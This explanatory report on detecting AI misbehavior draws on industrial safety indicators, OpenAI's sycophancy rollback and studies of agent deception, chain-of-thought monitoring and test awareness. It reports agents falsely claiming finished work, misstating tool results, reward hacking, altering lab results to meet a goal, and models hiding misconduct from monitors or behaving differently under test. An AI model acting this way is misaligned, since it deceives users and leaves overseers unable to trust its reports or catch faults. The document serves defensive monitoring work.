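*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. An AI model rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, or about one in 1,300.

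The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had apparently made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values gave ratings well below average and often expressed regret.

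The likely explanation is that ratings capture harm that users notice before they rate. Someone who regrets sending a message the chatbot wrote knows that something went wrong, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy does not. The insurer's misled customers would not know either until their claims deadline passed.

The conversations were real, but the study could not show what caused the ratings. Only some users rate conversations, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training and which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers with this model did not raise the share of risky ones by much, so companies can use human preferences without copying all the faults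 of raw ratings. However, it did not lower the share by much either.

### Weighing user ratings against expert doubts

User feedback often catches real faults. OpenAI still calls thumbs ratings "often useful" in its postmortem, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also helped expose HH by complaining publicly as soon as it launched. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", which the chatbot said "has potential". Unlike the A/B test, which reduced thousands of reactions to averages, the complaints described a specific fault.

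Expert impressions can be wrong, and HH may make them look more reliable than they are because the testers were right. The postmortem gives no count of updates that felt off to someone but caused no trouble. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 launches have a serious behavioral fault, and that at least one tester feels uneasy about 80% of the faulty launches and 25% of the sound ones. Testers would flag about 278 launches, only 40 of them faulty. If any tester could veto a launch, the company would block about six sound launches for every faulty one.

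A better rule would let a tester's unease trigger a test:

1. The tester describes the behavior clearly enough for someone else to check it.
2. The release team asks whether any existing evaluation measures that behavior, and whether the behavior could itself raise the business metrics. Good results on a metric that misses the behavior, or rises with it, do not count against the warning.
3. The launch waits for a fixed time, perhaps a week, while someone runs a targeted test with a pass mark set in advance.
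4. The company blocks the launch if the update fails. If it passes, or if nobody can turn the concern into a test, the launch goes ahead in stages while staff read a sample of conversations.

If the targeted test caught 80% of faulty updates and wrongly failed 10% of sound ones, the company would block about 56 of the 1,000 launches, and 32 of those would be faulty. This assumes that the test and the testers make unrelated mistakes. The rule would still miss the ten faulty updates that nobody flagged and eight that passed the test. The section "Turning warnings into decisions" covers how organizations should handle testers who continue to disagree.

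Staff could have run a simple test for HH by giving the old and new versions 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea, then asking people who did not know which version was which to pick the more flattering answer to each. If the versions were equally flattering, they would pick the new one in more than 57% of pairs only about one time in 40. The public noticed the problem within two days, so a test for flattery would probably have found it.

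But the old version in that comparison would have been GG, which was already too sycophantic. A company that compares each update only with the previous one can let a fault grow a little at a time. The test also needs a fixed limit, such as a maximum share of bad ideas that any version may endorse.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found that GPT-5 handled mental health crises better.

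Some users found the new model cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI was still pursuing the kind of metric that had favored HH, though this does not show that it weakened its checks.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its own actions. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, adds that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI gave up a more capable product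 because of how it behaved, which is strong evidence that behavior can now block a launch there.

The decision to cancel was easier than the one about HH in one respect, because formal tests had measured the problem. OpenAI had introduced a new suite of alignment evaluations with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. When it decided on HH in April 2025, it had only the testers' impressions. The cancellation does not show whether the company would now block a launch on impressions alone.

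## Choosing early-warning measures: lessons from industrial safety

OpenAI was able to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior because its staff had decided in advance which behaviors to test. Companies that handle explosive or toxic materials similarly need to choose measures that will warn them of an accident they may never have had. Two long investigations describe how BP failed to choose such measures at its refinery in Texas City, Texas.

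### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at the refinery were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that operators left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while flammable liquid filled a distillation tower. The liquid, normally six and a half feet deep, reached 158 feet while a miscalibrated gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. About 7,600 gallons overflowed in under two minutes through a drum that vented to the open air, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near work trailers, and injured 180.

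Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and other accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. The explosion was a failure of process safety, but BP had mostly measured personal safety.

A central finding of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, was that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its five US refineries for evidence that it was also controlling the risk of leaks and explosions. BP set up the panel at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board after the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, and the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. The panel had no mandate to find the causes of the explosion, so its findings concern how BP managed risk in general.

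A meeting in July 2004, eight months before the explosion, illustrates the mistake. According to the Board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), refinery managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that they had achieved a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. The refinery was also making record profits. Yet a ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire in March, and a contractor had died in a fall in May. The managers discussed unreliable equipment, but they had no plan to reverse the decline in process safety and had a new goal of cutting maintenance spending.

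BP had process measures too. Its Texas City refinery counted leaks, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. It also counted overdue inspections, which rose only slightly, from 1,641 in 2003 to 1,788 in 2004. But within that total, overdue inspections of relief valves fell from 565 to 263, while those of tanks rose from 9 to 342.

These numbers had little influence. In 2003, BP's safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but their next annual report to the committee included neither. BP left both measures out of managers' performance contracts. As reports moved up the company, staff also merged figures from different refineries, which made it harder for executives to see a trend at one site. Even for 2005, the refining division's annual safety report included only eight measures, four on injuries and driving, and four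 on the environment.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had a similar problem. CBS News reported that the Board criticized its focus on sites with high injury rates, which had drawn attention away from rare catastrophes. OSHA had made only one process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998.

Better measures alone might not have prevented the explosion. From 2002 on, audits and studies warned BP about poor maintenance and training, and the Board found that executives in London received them. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 included among its key risks that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". BP had nevertheless challenged its refineries to cut their budgets by another 25%. The improving injury rate gave executives a reason to think the warnings were exaggerated. A chart of leaks would have given them a reason to take the warnings seriously, although they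 could have disregarded it too.

### Why injury rates miss major accidents

Minor injuries and explosions mostly have different immediate causes. Gloves, guardrails and careful driving prevent many minor injuries but do not stop a corroded pipe from bursting.

Explosions are also much rarer than routine injuries. Suppose a refinery has 20 recordable injuries a year, and once in 30 years an explosion injures 180 people. In the other 29 years, explosions add nothing to the count. If managers halved the 20 routine injuries while the risk of an explosion tripled, the injury rate would show only the improvement until an explosion happened.

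The usual measure in the United States is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

**TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked**

Two hundred thousand hours is about a year's work for 100 people. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death, and near misses do not count.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined how much of a company's total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is due to chance. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If it had two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the difference would not be statistically significant. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a TRIR of 1.0 to within 0.05.

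The same arithmetic applies to any rare event. If the insurer confirmed three privacy breaches last quarter and one this quarter, chance alone could explain the two-thirds reduction a manager might report. With four breaches in total, a fall at least that large would occur about 31% of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Hallowell and colleagues also analyzed monthly records from ten construction companies over 15 years. They concluded that changes in TRIR are 96–98% random and that predicting future rates takes at least 100 months of data. Two problems make these results less certain. The paper reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which cannot be right for ten companies because it would require about 109 million full-time workers. The 96–98% figure also depends on the model used, because it measures how often the best model failed to predict the observed rate.

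The same study found no association between TRIR and deaths. This contradicts the safety pyramid, a theory from Herbert Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents. According to the theory, minor and severe injuries occur in fixed ratios and share the same causes, so a company that prevents the minor ones will also prevent deaths. Hallowell and colleagues say they have debunked the theory, but deaths are so rare that a study could easily miss a real link. Their paper does not give the number of deaths in the data or the smallest link they could have detected.

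A narrower version of Heinrich's idea may still be right. The Baker Panel believed that weak management systems were the root cause of most personal and process safety accidents, although it recognized that good personal safety did not guarantee good process safety. Small events can also be warning signs of large ones that would happen in the same way. The drum that overflowed at Texas City had released flammable vapor in eight known earlier incidents, and BP had investigated only three of them.

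Data from one refinery cannot show how reliably leaks predict explosions, and a rising leak count may partly reflect better reporting. But a leak, unlike a sprained ankle, is a step toward an explosion. At the insurer, an attempt to open the wrong customer's file is like the leak, while a complaint about the agent's tone is like the sprained ankle.

### Latent conditions and failed defenses

*Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, builds on the psychologist James Reason's model of how small faults combine into large accidents. An organization has several layers of defense against a serious accident, such as sound design, maintenance, alarms and trained staff. Each layer has holes, and a major accident happens when holes in several layers line up, though one large hole may be enough. Many holes are what Reason called latent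 conditions, which designers or managers often create years before an accident.

Texas City had many latent conditions. The tower's gauge relied on a data sheet that had probably not been updated since 1975. A required study of the pressure-relief system was 13 years overdue. Cost had discouraged managers from replacing the drum with a flare, which would have burned off the vapor safely. By the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. High liquid levels had occurred in almost every startup since 2000, and staff had come to accept them, an example of the normalization of deviance (see "Turning warnings into decisions").

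Measuring each safeguard separately can reveal a decline before an accident does. Suppose a plant startup ends in an accident only if four safeguards all fail, and each fails independently 10% of the time. The risk is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If neglect raises each failure rate to 30%, the risk becomes 0.3⁴, or 81 in 10,000. The next 20 startups would still have about an 85% chance of passing without an accident, so the accident record would probably look unchanged. But if staff tested each safeguard 20 times, they would find about 24 failures in total instead of the usual eight.

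Safeguards often fail together. At Texas City, budget cuts affected maintenance, training and staffing at the same time. The true risk can therefore be much higher than the product of the separate failure rates, so an organization should not use that product to declare itself safe.

### Giving each safeguard two indicators

HSE wrote its guide with Britain's Chemical Industries Association. It is mainly for sites with major chemical hazards, but HSE says other organizations can use the method as well. The core of it works like this:

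1. Choose a hazard and describe what could go wrong and why.
2. Name the safeguards that should prevent the accident or limit the damage.
3. Decide what success means for each safeguard, and choose a lagging indicator that shows whether the safeguard has achieved it.
4. Find the parts of the safeguard that must work every time or that tend to deteriorate, and choose a leading indicator for them.
5. Set a tolerance for the leading indicator, which is the point at which senior managers must hear about a deviation.
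6. Investigate every failure and every breach of tolerance, and review the indicators from time to time.

HSE calls the use of a leading and a lagging indicator together "dual assurance". The lagging indicator can count safeguard failures that happened to harm nobody, rather than injuries.

In the guide's main example, a company stores chemicals in 160 tanks. One hazard is a leak from a worn hose or valve, and the safeguard is inspection and maintenance. The lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks from failed equipment. One leading indicator is the share of safety-critical equipment that works properly when tested, and another is the share of repairs that staff finish on time. HSE considered a more common measure, progress with the inspection schedule, which can be on track even when equipment is broken, but rejected it because test results are closer to the desired outcome.

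The example has no more than two leading indicators per safeguard, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. HSE also wants the management team, rather than the person who runs the activity, to set the tolerance. It says organizations usually collect the necessary data already. Texas City was an exception. When its operations manager began to compile process measures in 2005, she and her staff had to phone and email unit heads for the numbers.

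### An example: changing customer records without permission

Suppose the insurer lets its agent update customers' addresses and bank details on request. One hazard is that the agent changes a record without permission, perhaps because it confuses two customers or "corrects" a detail nobody asked it to change. A wrong bank account number could send a claim payment to a stranger.

The insurer's safeguard is a permission check, a separate program between the agent and the database. Customers prove their identity and confirm each change on a form, and the program blocks any change that does not match a confirmation. The agent cannot edit the program or the confirmations.

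| Step | The insurer's choice |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent changes a customer's record without permission |
| Safeguard | The permission check |
| Success | Every change in the database matches a customer's confirmation |
| Leading indicator | The share of 1,000 unauthorized test changes that the check blocks, measured on a copy of the system every day and before every update |
| Lagging indicator | The number of changes in the real database that match no confirmation, counted every night |
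| Tolerance | 100% of test changes blocked and no unmatched changes |
| Action if exceeded | The engineer on duty withdraws the agent's power to change records within 15 minutes, and staff make the changes by hand |

After withdrawing the permission, staff would reverse any unauthorized changes, tell the affected customers, and review everything the agent had changed since the last clean test. The agent would regain its permission only after engineers fixed the cause and the check passed all the tests again.

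A tolerance of zero is reasonable here because the check is ordinary software with a fixed rule, so a single failure means something is broken. If an update broke the check for 1% of all changes, 1,000 random tests would almost certainly reveal it. Even with no failures in 1,000 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The management team should know how much work the action would create before agreeing to it. If the agent makes 50,000 changes a month and a person needs three minutes for each, a one-day suspension would give staff about 83 hours of work. If nobody has planned for this, a manager may be tempted to leave the agent running during a busy week.

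Staff should base the nightly count on the database's own log of changes. The permission check's log would not show a change if the agent got around the check, for example through the tool that files claims.

The two indicators may disagree. If the check blocks every test change but unauthorized changes still appear in the database, the safeguard is failing, and the agent has probably found a route that the tests do not cover. If tests fail but the database shows no unauthorized changes, the check may be broken, and the agent may not have attempted an unauthorized change since it broke. HSE would suspect instead that the leading indicator is too far removed from the control that matters, but that conclusion could be dangerous when the hazard is rare. The insurer should treat the failed test as real until someone finds another explanation.

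The insurer could add a second leading indicator by counting the unauthorized changes that the check blocks in live use, each of which is a near miss. If the number rose from 200 to 2,000 a month after an update, the agent's behavior would clearly have changed, even though no customer would have suffered and the resolution rate might not have moved. A strict outcome-only rule would give nobody a reason to count these near misses.

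### Do leading indicators predict accidents?

Blocked changes are hard to classify. They have already happened, which suggests a lagging indicator, but they also warn of future harm, as a leading indicator would. In *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009), Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued that the Baker Panel and HSE used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently, and that the distinction mattered less than whether an indicator measures how well safeguards work. HSE's guide, for example, defines leading indicators both as measures of the inputs that safety requires and as failings that staff discover during routine checks. An auditor can therefore accept either label for blocked changes, as long as someone counts them.

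A more serious criticism is that leading indicators have often not been validated well. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge that they had used TRIR to test whether leading indicators were predictive. If changes in TRIR are mostly due to chance, a useful indicator could fail that test, and one that passed might predict only minor injuries. Testing indicators against major accidents would be better, but most companies have too few of them for a statistical test.

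The data behind a leading indicator can also be wrong. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections between 2000 and mid-2006, but the Baker Panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there that were overdue for inspection. The Toledo refinery counted each overdue measuring point on a pipe, while the Carson refinery counted whole piping systems, so BP could not compare the two refineries' figures. At Texas City, supervisors knew that the tower's gauge was faulty but signed off before the startup on equipment checks that had not been done, so a measure of completed checks would have shown none missing.

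Defenders of leading indicators accept some of this. The Baker Panel called them "not absolutely predictive", since equipment can fail even when its inspections are up to date. It still saw no reason for BP to wait for the industry to agree on a standard set, because BP had enough expertise to design its own. HSE expects organizations to correct their indicators over time by looking for conflicting results within each pair of leading and lagging indicators and by regularly reviewing the tolerances.

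Another reply is that we can trust an indicator if it is directly connected to a safeguard. In the American Society of Safety Professionals podcast *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), Elif Erkal of the Construction Safety Research Alliance recommends assessing the controls on high-energy hazards. Nobody needs a statistical study to know that a heavy load hanging over workers is dangerous without a barrier, but a study would still be useful to show whether companies that score well on such assessments have fewer deaths.

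By this standard, the insurer's test of its permission check is a strong indicator, because unauthorized changes can get through whenever the check fails. The share of employees who have completed a course on AI safety is a much weaker indicator. It could be 100% even if the check were broken, so anyone who proposes it should have evidence that the course changes what people do.

### How AI systems differ from refineries

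Engineers know most of the ways a storage tank can fail. HSE's example sorts them into seven groups, including corrosion, overfilling and wear. Nobody has a comparably complete list for AI agents.

Unlike corrosion, an agent may also look for a way around a safeguard. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a model that could not find enough eligible patients for a clinical trial changed patients' lab results. A designer who had thought only about limiting invitations might have left those results unprotected. An agent that keeps trying different tools until one works can find a hole that random failures would rarely expose.

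AI systems also change faster than industrial plants. Pipes usually wear thin over years, and HSE suggests reviewing the whole set of indicators every few years, or sooner if the plant or its staff changes. A new model or prompt could change the behaviour of the insurer's agent overnight, so the insurer tests the permission check before every update, and every day in case a supplier changes something without notice.

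Accident records for AI agents are short, and many concern models that companies no longer use. Texas City had a much longer record, with 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, and BP still misjudged the danger. Airlines have few crashes to learn from, so they also study data from ordinary flights, as "Making the case for monitoring with no early payoff" explains.

The insurer can break its permission check on purpose in a copy of the system. A refinery cannot safely flood a working tower to see whether all its defenses hold, and it might wait many years for 20 real failures of a single safeguard. At the insurer, one team could introduce 20 faults, such as a check that ignores the customer's identity or approves every change of phone number, without telling the people who run the daily tests. If the tests caught 18, the insurer would know which two kinds of test to add.

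This exercise can cover only faults that someone has thought of. It also tests the permission check rather than the agent, so it cannot show why the agent attempts unauthorized changes or whether it reports them honestly.

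## Recording signs of deception

To find out whether the insurer's agent reports its actions honestly, someone has to compare what it tells customers with the record of what it did. A mismatch is a signal of deception. For example, the agent might tell a customer that it filed a storm-damage claim when the log shows that the filing failed.

Smyth and colleagues use a similar test for what they call overclaiming. They check whether an agent's final response conflicts with evidence in its context, the material available to the agent as it wrote. A reviewer can apply this test without guessing what the agent intended.

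### Separating deception signals from other faults

Agents make false or doubtful statements for several reasons. A reviewer can usually tell these reasons apart by checking what the agent had on record at the time.

| Case | What the insurer's agent tells the customer | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deception signal | "I've filed your claim." | The filing tool had just returned an error |
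| Honest error | "I've filed your claim." | The tool reported success, but the database later lost the entry |
| Unsupported answer | "Your policy covers hail." | The agent never opened the policy, which may or may not cover hail |
| Sycophancy | "You're right, that estimate is far too low." | The customer had complained about the estimate, and the agent had nothing to compare it with |

The cases can overlap. If the agent had just read an inspector's report that supported the estimate, its agreement would be both sycophancy and a deception signal. An unsupported answer is also a deception signal if the agent says it checked the policy.

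*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behavior, recommends judging an action separately from the later report about it. If an agent uploads three of five files and reports that it uploaded all five, the failed uploads and the false report are separate faults. At the insurer, the false report is often worse, because a customer who is told that a filing failed can try again.

The record can show that the agent made a statement, that a log entry conflicts with it, and that the agent had access to that entry when it wrote, but not that the agent meant to mislead anyone. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical tasks that reported success after making no progress at all. Their behavior is consistent with either misjudging the situation or using the report as a default way to end the task. The insurer has to file the missing claim whatever the cause. The cause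 matters more when engineers choose a fix, since clearer error messages would help an agent that misreads its tools but might not help one that reports success by default.

### Types of deception signal and how common they are

OpenAI tracks several types of deception. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used AI graders to label responses from a sample of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The last column below is a judgment about the least access a reviewer would normally need.

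| Behavior | Cases per 100,000 responses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 34.5 | Final answer |
| Claims to be working in the background when it is not | 8.3 | Tool log |
| Claims to have finished a task without doing so | 259.1 | Tool log |
| Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 206.8 | Tool log |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 35.2 | Tool log |
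| Presents uncertain information as certain | 246.8 | Often written reasoning |
| Presents information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not | 322.3 | Written reasoning |

Each rate is below 0.33%, but the sample left out business customers and the programming interface that companies use to build agents. The insurer should therefore measure its own rates.

### Final answers and tool logs

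Final answers are the easiest evidence to collect. They can reveal impossible claims, and users sometimes report false claims. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, 10.3% of the reports described an agent misrepresenting its own actions. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged.

Checking an agent's report against its tool logs can uncover unfaithful claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). In a separate set of disputed claims, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and announced that it was done, but had sent the work to the wrong repository. A dashboard that counted passed tests would have recorded this as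 a success.

That 37% cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's rates. A report on a long programming task contains many claims, while an ordinary chat answer may contain none about the model's own work. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go further than the log supports, so their figure includes unsupported answers as well as deception signals.

An agent's false report can hide the defects it missed. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users would have known to look again.

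Access to a log helps only if someone compares it with the agent's claims. The AI judges that Advani tested did little better than guessing, even when they could read the whole conversation. Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, that lists the claims in a report and checks each one against the log. Measured against human labels, it caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find any unfaithful claims. The detector may do worse on other kinds of work, because Yang and colleagues designed it around patterns in the same collection of programming sessions.

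A cheaper option is a simple statistical classifier that weighs words and phrases. In Advani's customer-service data, one scored 0.83, while the best judge scored 0.65 on the same scale. Once the insurer had enough labeled examples to train a classifier, it could use it to decide which conversations to check first.

### Rule violations in successful tasks

Some researchers have reviewed tasks that agents completed successfully to look for broken rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, gave three models simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 then read every transcript alongside the company's policy and checked six things, including whether the agent had followed the rules, done what it claimed and reported data accurately.

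Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one check. Mistral-Large-3 completed 68% of the retail tasks but only 16% without a violation, while Kimi-K2-Thinking completed 61% of them and 27% without a violation. A company that chose between the two by completion rate would have picked Mistral-Large-3, which broke more rules.

Many of these violations were not signs of deception. In the airline tasks, false claims about actions and misreported data made up 24% of GPT-5's violations, 20% of Kimi's and 43% of Mistral's. Most of the others involved breaking or misstating a policy. The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and agreed with the judge in about 94% of cases. They reviewed only flagged cases, so the review does not show how many violations the judge missed.

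*Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives an even higher figure, with violations in 48 of the 58 runs (83%) where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score. However, in 128 of 140 Claude runs, the violations included messaging the user and calling a tool at the same time, which breaks the test's protocol but would rarely hurt a customer. Auditors should check which rules the agents broke before reacting to a high violation rate.

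### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a second model, the monitor, can detect misbehavior from this text. The December 2025 study used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the model.
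- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use outputs with a property that researchers can measure reliably, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The monitor was given only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Its score was the share of positive cases it flagged multiplied by the share of negative cases it cleared. A monitor that flagged 80% of misbehavior and cleared 90% of good behavior would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score zero.

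In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those given only its actions and answers. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer. One exception was a test of reasoning about sycophancy, where scores were very low. The tests were artificial, so the results may not carry over to misbehavior in real use.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitor, but less when the monitor was given only the model's answer and not its new reasoning. The insurer therefore shouldn't rely on asking its agent whether it filed a claim.

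Written reasoning can also be incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

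Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, may help with those remaining cases. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. On math problems, monitors that read a written chain of thought could do as well as the probe. Activations would therefore be most useful where the text is missing or incomplete. Training a probe requires labeled examples of the behavior, and only someone who runs the model can use the probe.

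### What buyers and developers can see

A company that buys access to a model can record whatever passes through its own software, which normally includes prompts, final answers, tool calls and tool results. If a vendor hosts the whole agent, the company may get only the conversation unless its contract also guarantees access to the tool log.

Access to a model's reasoning depends on the developer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return the full reasoning, a summary, or only an unreadable cryptographic signature. OpenAI provides only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its web console but returns only a signature to customers' software. A summary may leave out the sentence a reviewer needs, so the insurer should use summaries to find leads and rely on tool logs for proof.

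Only the developer of a closed model can see its activations, the rewards used in training, and patterns across many customers. A buyer can still ask the developer for its measured rates of false claims and its monitorability results, and ask whether training ever rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can record the reasoning and activations, though it may know little about the training.

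### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and reports that it was the most common misaligned behavior in the study. The rate fell to 11 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35 in GPT-5.4.

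OpenAI classifies the behavior as reward hacking, a training fault in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Williams and colleagues do not identify which reward was at fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) labels the behavior "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that using the calculator spared the model from having to cite sources.

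Users had little reason to complain, since they would probably get a correct sum and an apparent web search. A business metric would count them as satisfied. Even a count of tool calls could mislead, because more browser use might look like more careful research. But someone reading the tool log could see that the model had sent arithmetic to the browser.

A search for known faults would also have missed it at first. Each grader in such a search looks for one listed behavior, which makes it easy to compare rates between versions but misses unlisted behavior. In an open-ended audit, an AI reviewer reads many responses and reports any conduct that seems misaligned. If researchers decide the conduct is new, they write a grader to count it from then on.

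Williams and colleagues ran this kind of audit on simulated conversations, in which a new model answers messages from real past conversations. They concluded that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They tested it in hindsight on one fairly common fault, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would find subtler faults. ("Finding rare behavior by sampling and screening" covers the accuracy of the simulations.) The insurer could run its known-fault graders every night and an open-ended audit of a few hundred transcripts after each update.

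### Will written reasoning remain useful?

According to the system card for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, the model's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's but slightly easier than GPT-5.2's. Scores fell most in two groups of tests. After reading examples by hand, OpenAI's staff concluded that much of the decline probably came from graders disagreeing about what counted as misbehavior. The company plans to drop the two evaluations responsible from future system cards until it can improve them. This is reasonable, but it removes the worst results, so buyers should ask for the replacements. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so outsiders can now run many of the tests themselves.

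Models do not yet seem able to control their reasoning well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They complied less often when they reasoned for longer, and larger models complied somewhat more often. Following a style instruction is only a rough stand-in for hiding misconduct, and OpenAI does not know why control is so low or whether it will stay that way.

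New model designs may be a bigger problem because some models do part of their reasoning in internal states instead of text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tested monitors trained on text translations of those states. The translations made up for the missing reasoning in math problems but not in question answering.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each piece of text. Monitors did much worse with only actions and answers than with the reasoning. In several examples from a small model, more loops led to shorter final answers that left out explanations still present in the reasoning. A company that kept only the final answers would have lost those explanations.

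### Tests that models recognize

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. In tests of alignment, the model reasoned about oversight in 62–76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. OpenAI says elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Clean test results are therefore weaker evidence than clean records from live use, if someone checks the live records just as carefully.

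### Why developers should not train against a monitor

A developer whose monitor finds misconduct in a model's reasoning may want to penalize that reasoning in training. The penalty could reduce the misconduct, or it could teach the model to leave signs of it out of its reasoning. The monitor would raise fewer alarms either way, so the developer could lose its warning system and think the model had improved. OpenAI reports that it has seen training on reasoning teach models to omit these signs, and it has a policy against grading reasoning directly.

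In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. That is reassuring about this incident, but more training of the same kind could still damage monitorability.

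A buyer can create similar pressure without training anything. If the insurer rewrote its agent's instructions until the monitor stopped raising alarms, it might end up with an agent that misleads customers in ways the monitor does not detect. The insurer should keep at least one check that it never uses to tune the agent.

### A check for the insurer's agent

The insurer can start with the claims database. Suppose that its agent tells 40,000 customers a month that it has filed a claim, and that 1,000 of those statements are false. The check would work like this:

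1. The insurer requires the agent to give a claim number whenever it confirms a filing. Software collects these confirmations, along with any other message that seems to report a filing.
2. The software looks in the database for a claim with the same number, customer and type of loss.
3. If there is no match after an hour, a member of staff reads the conversation and the tool log, files the claim if necessary and contacts the customer.

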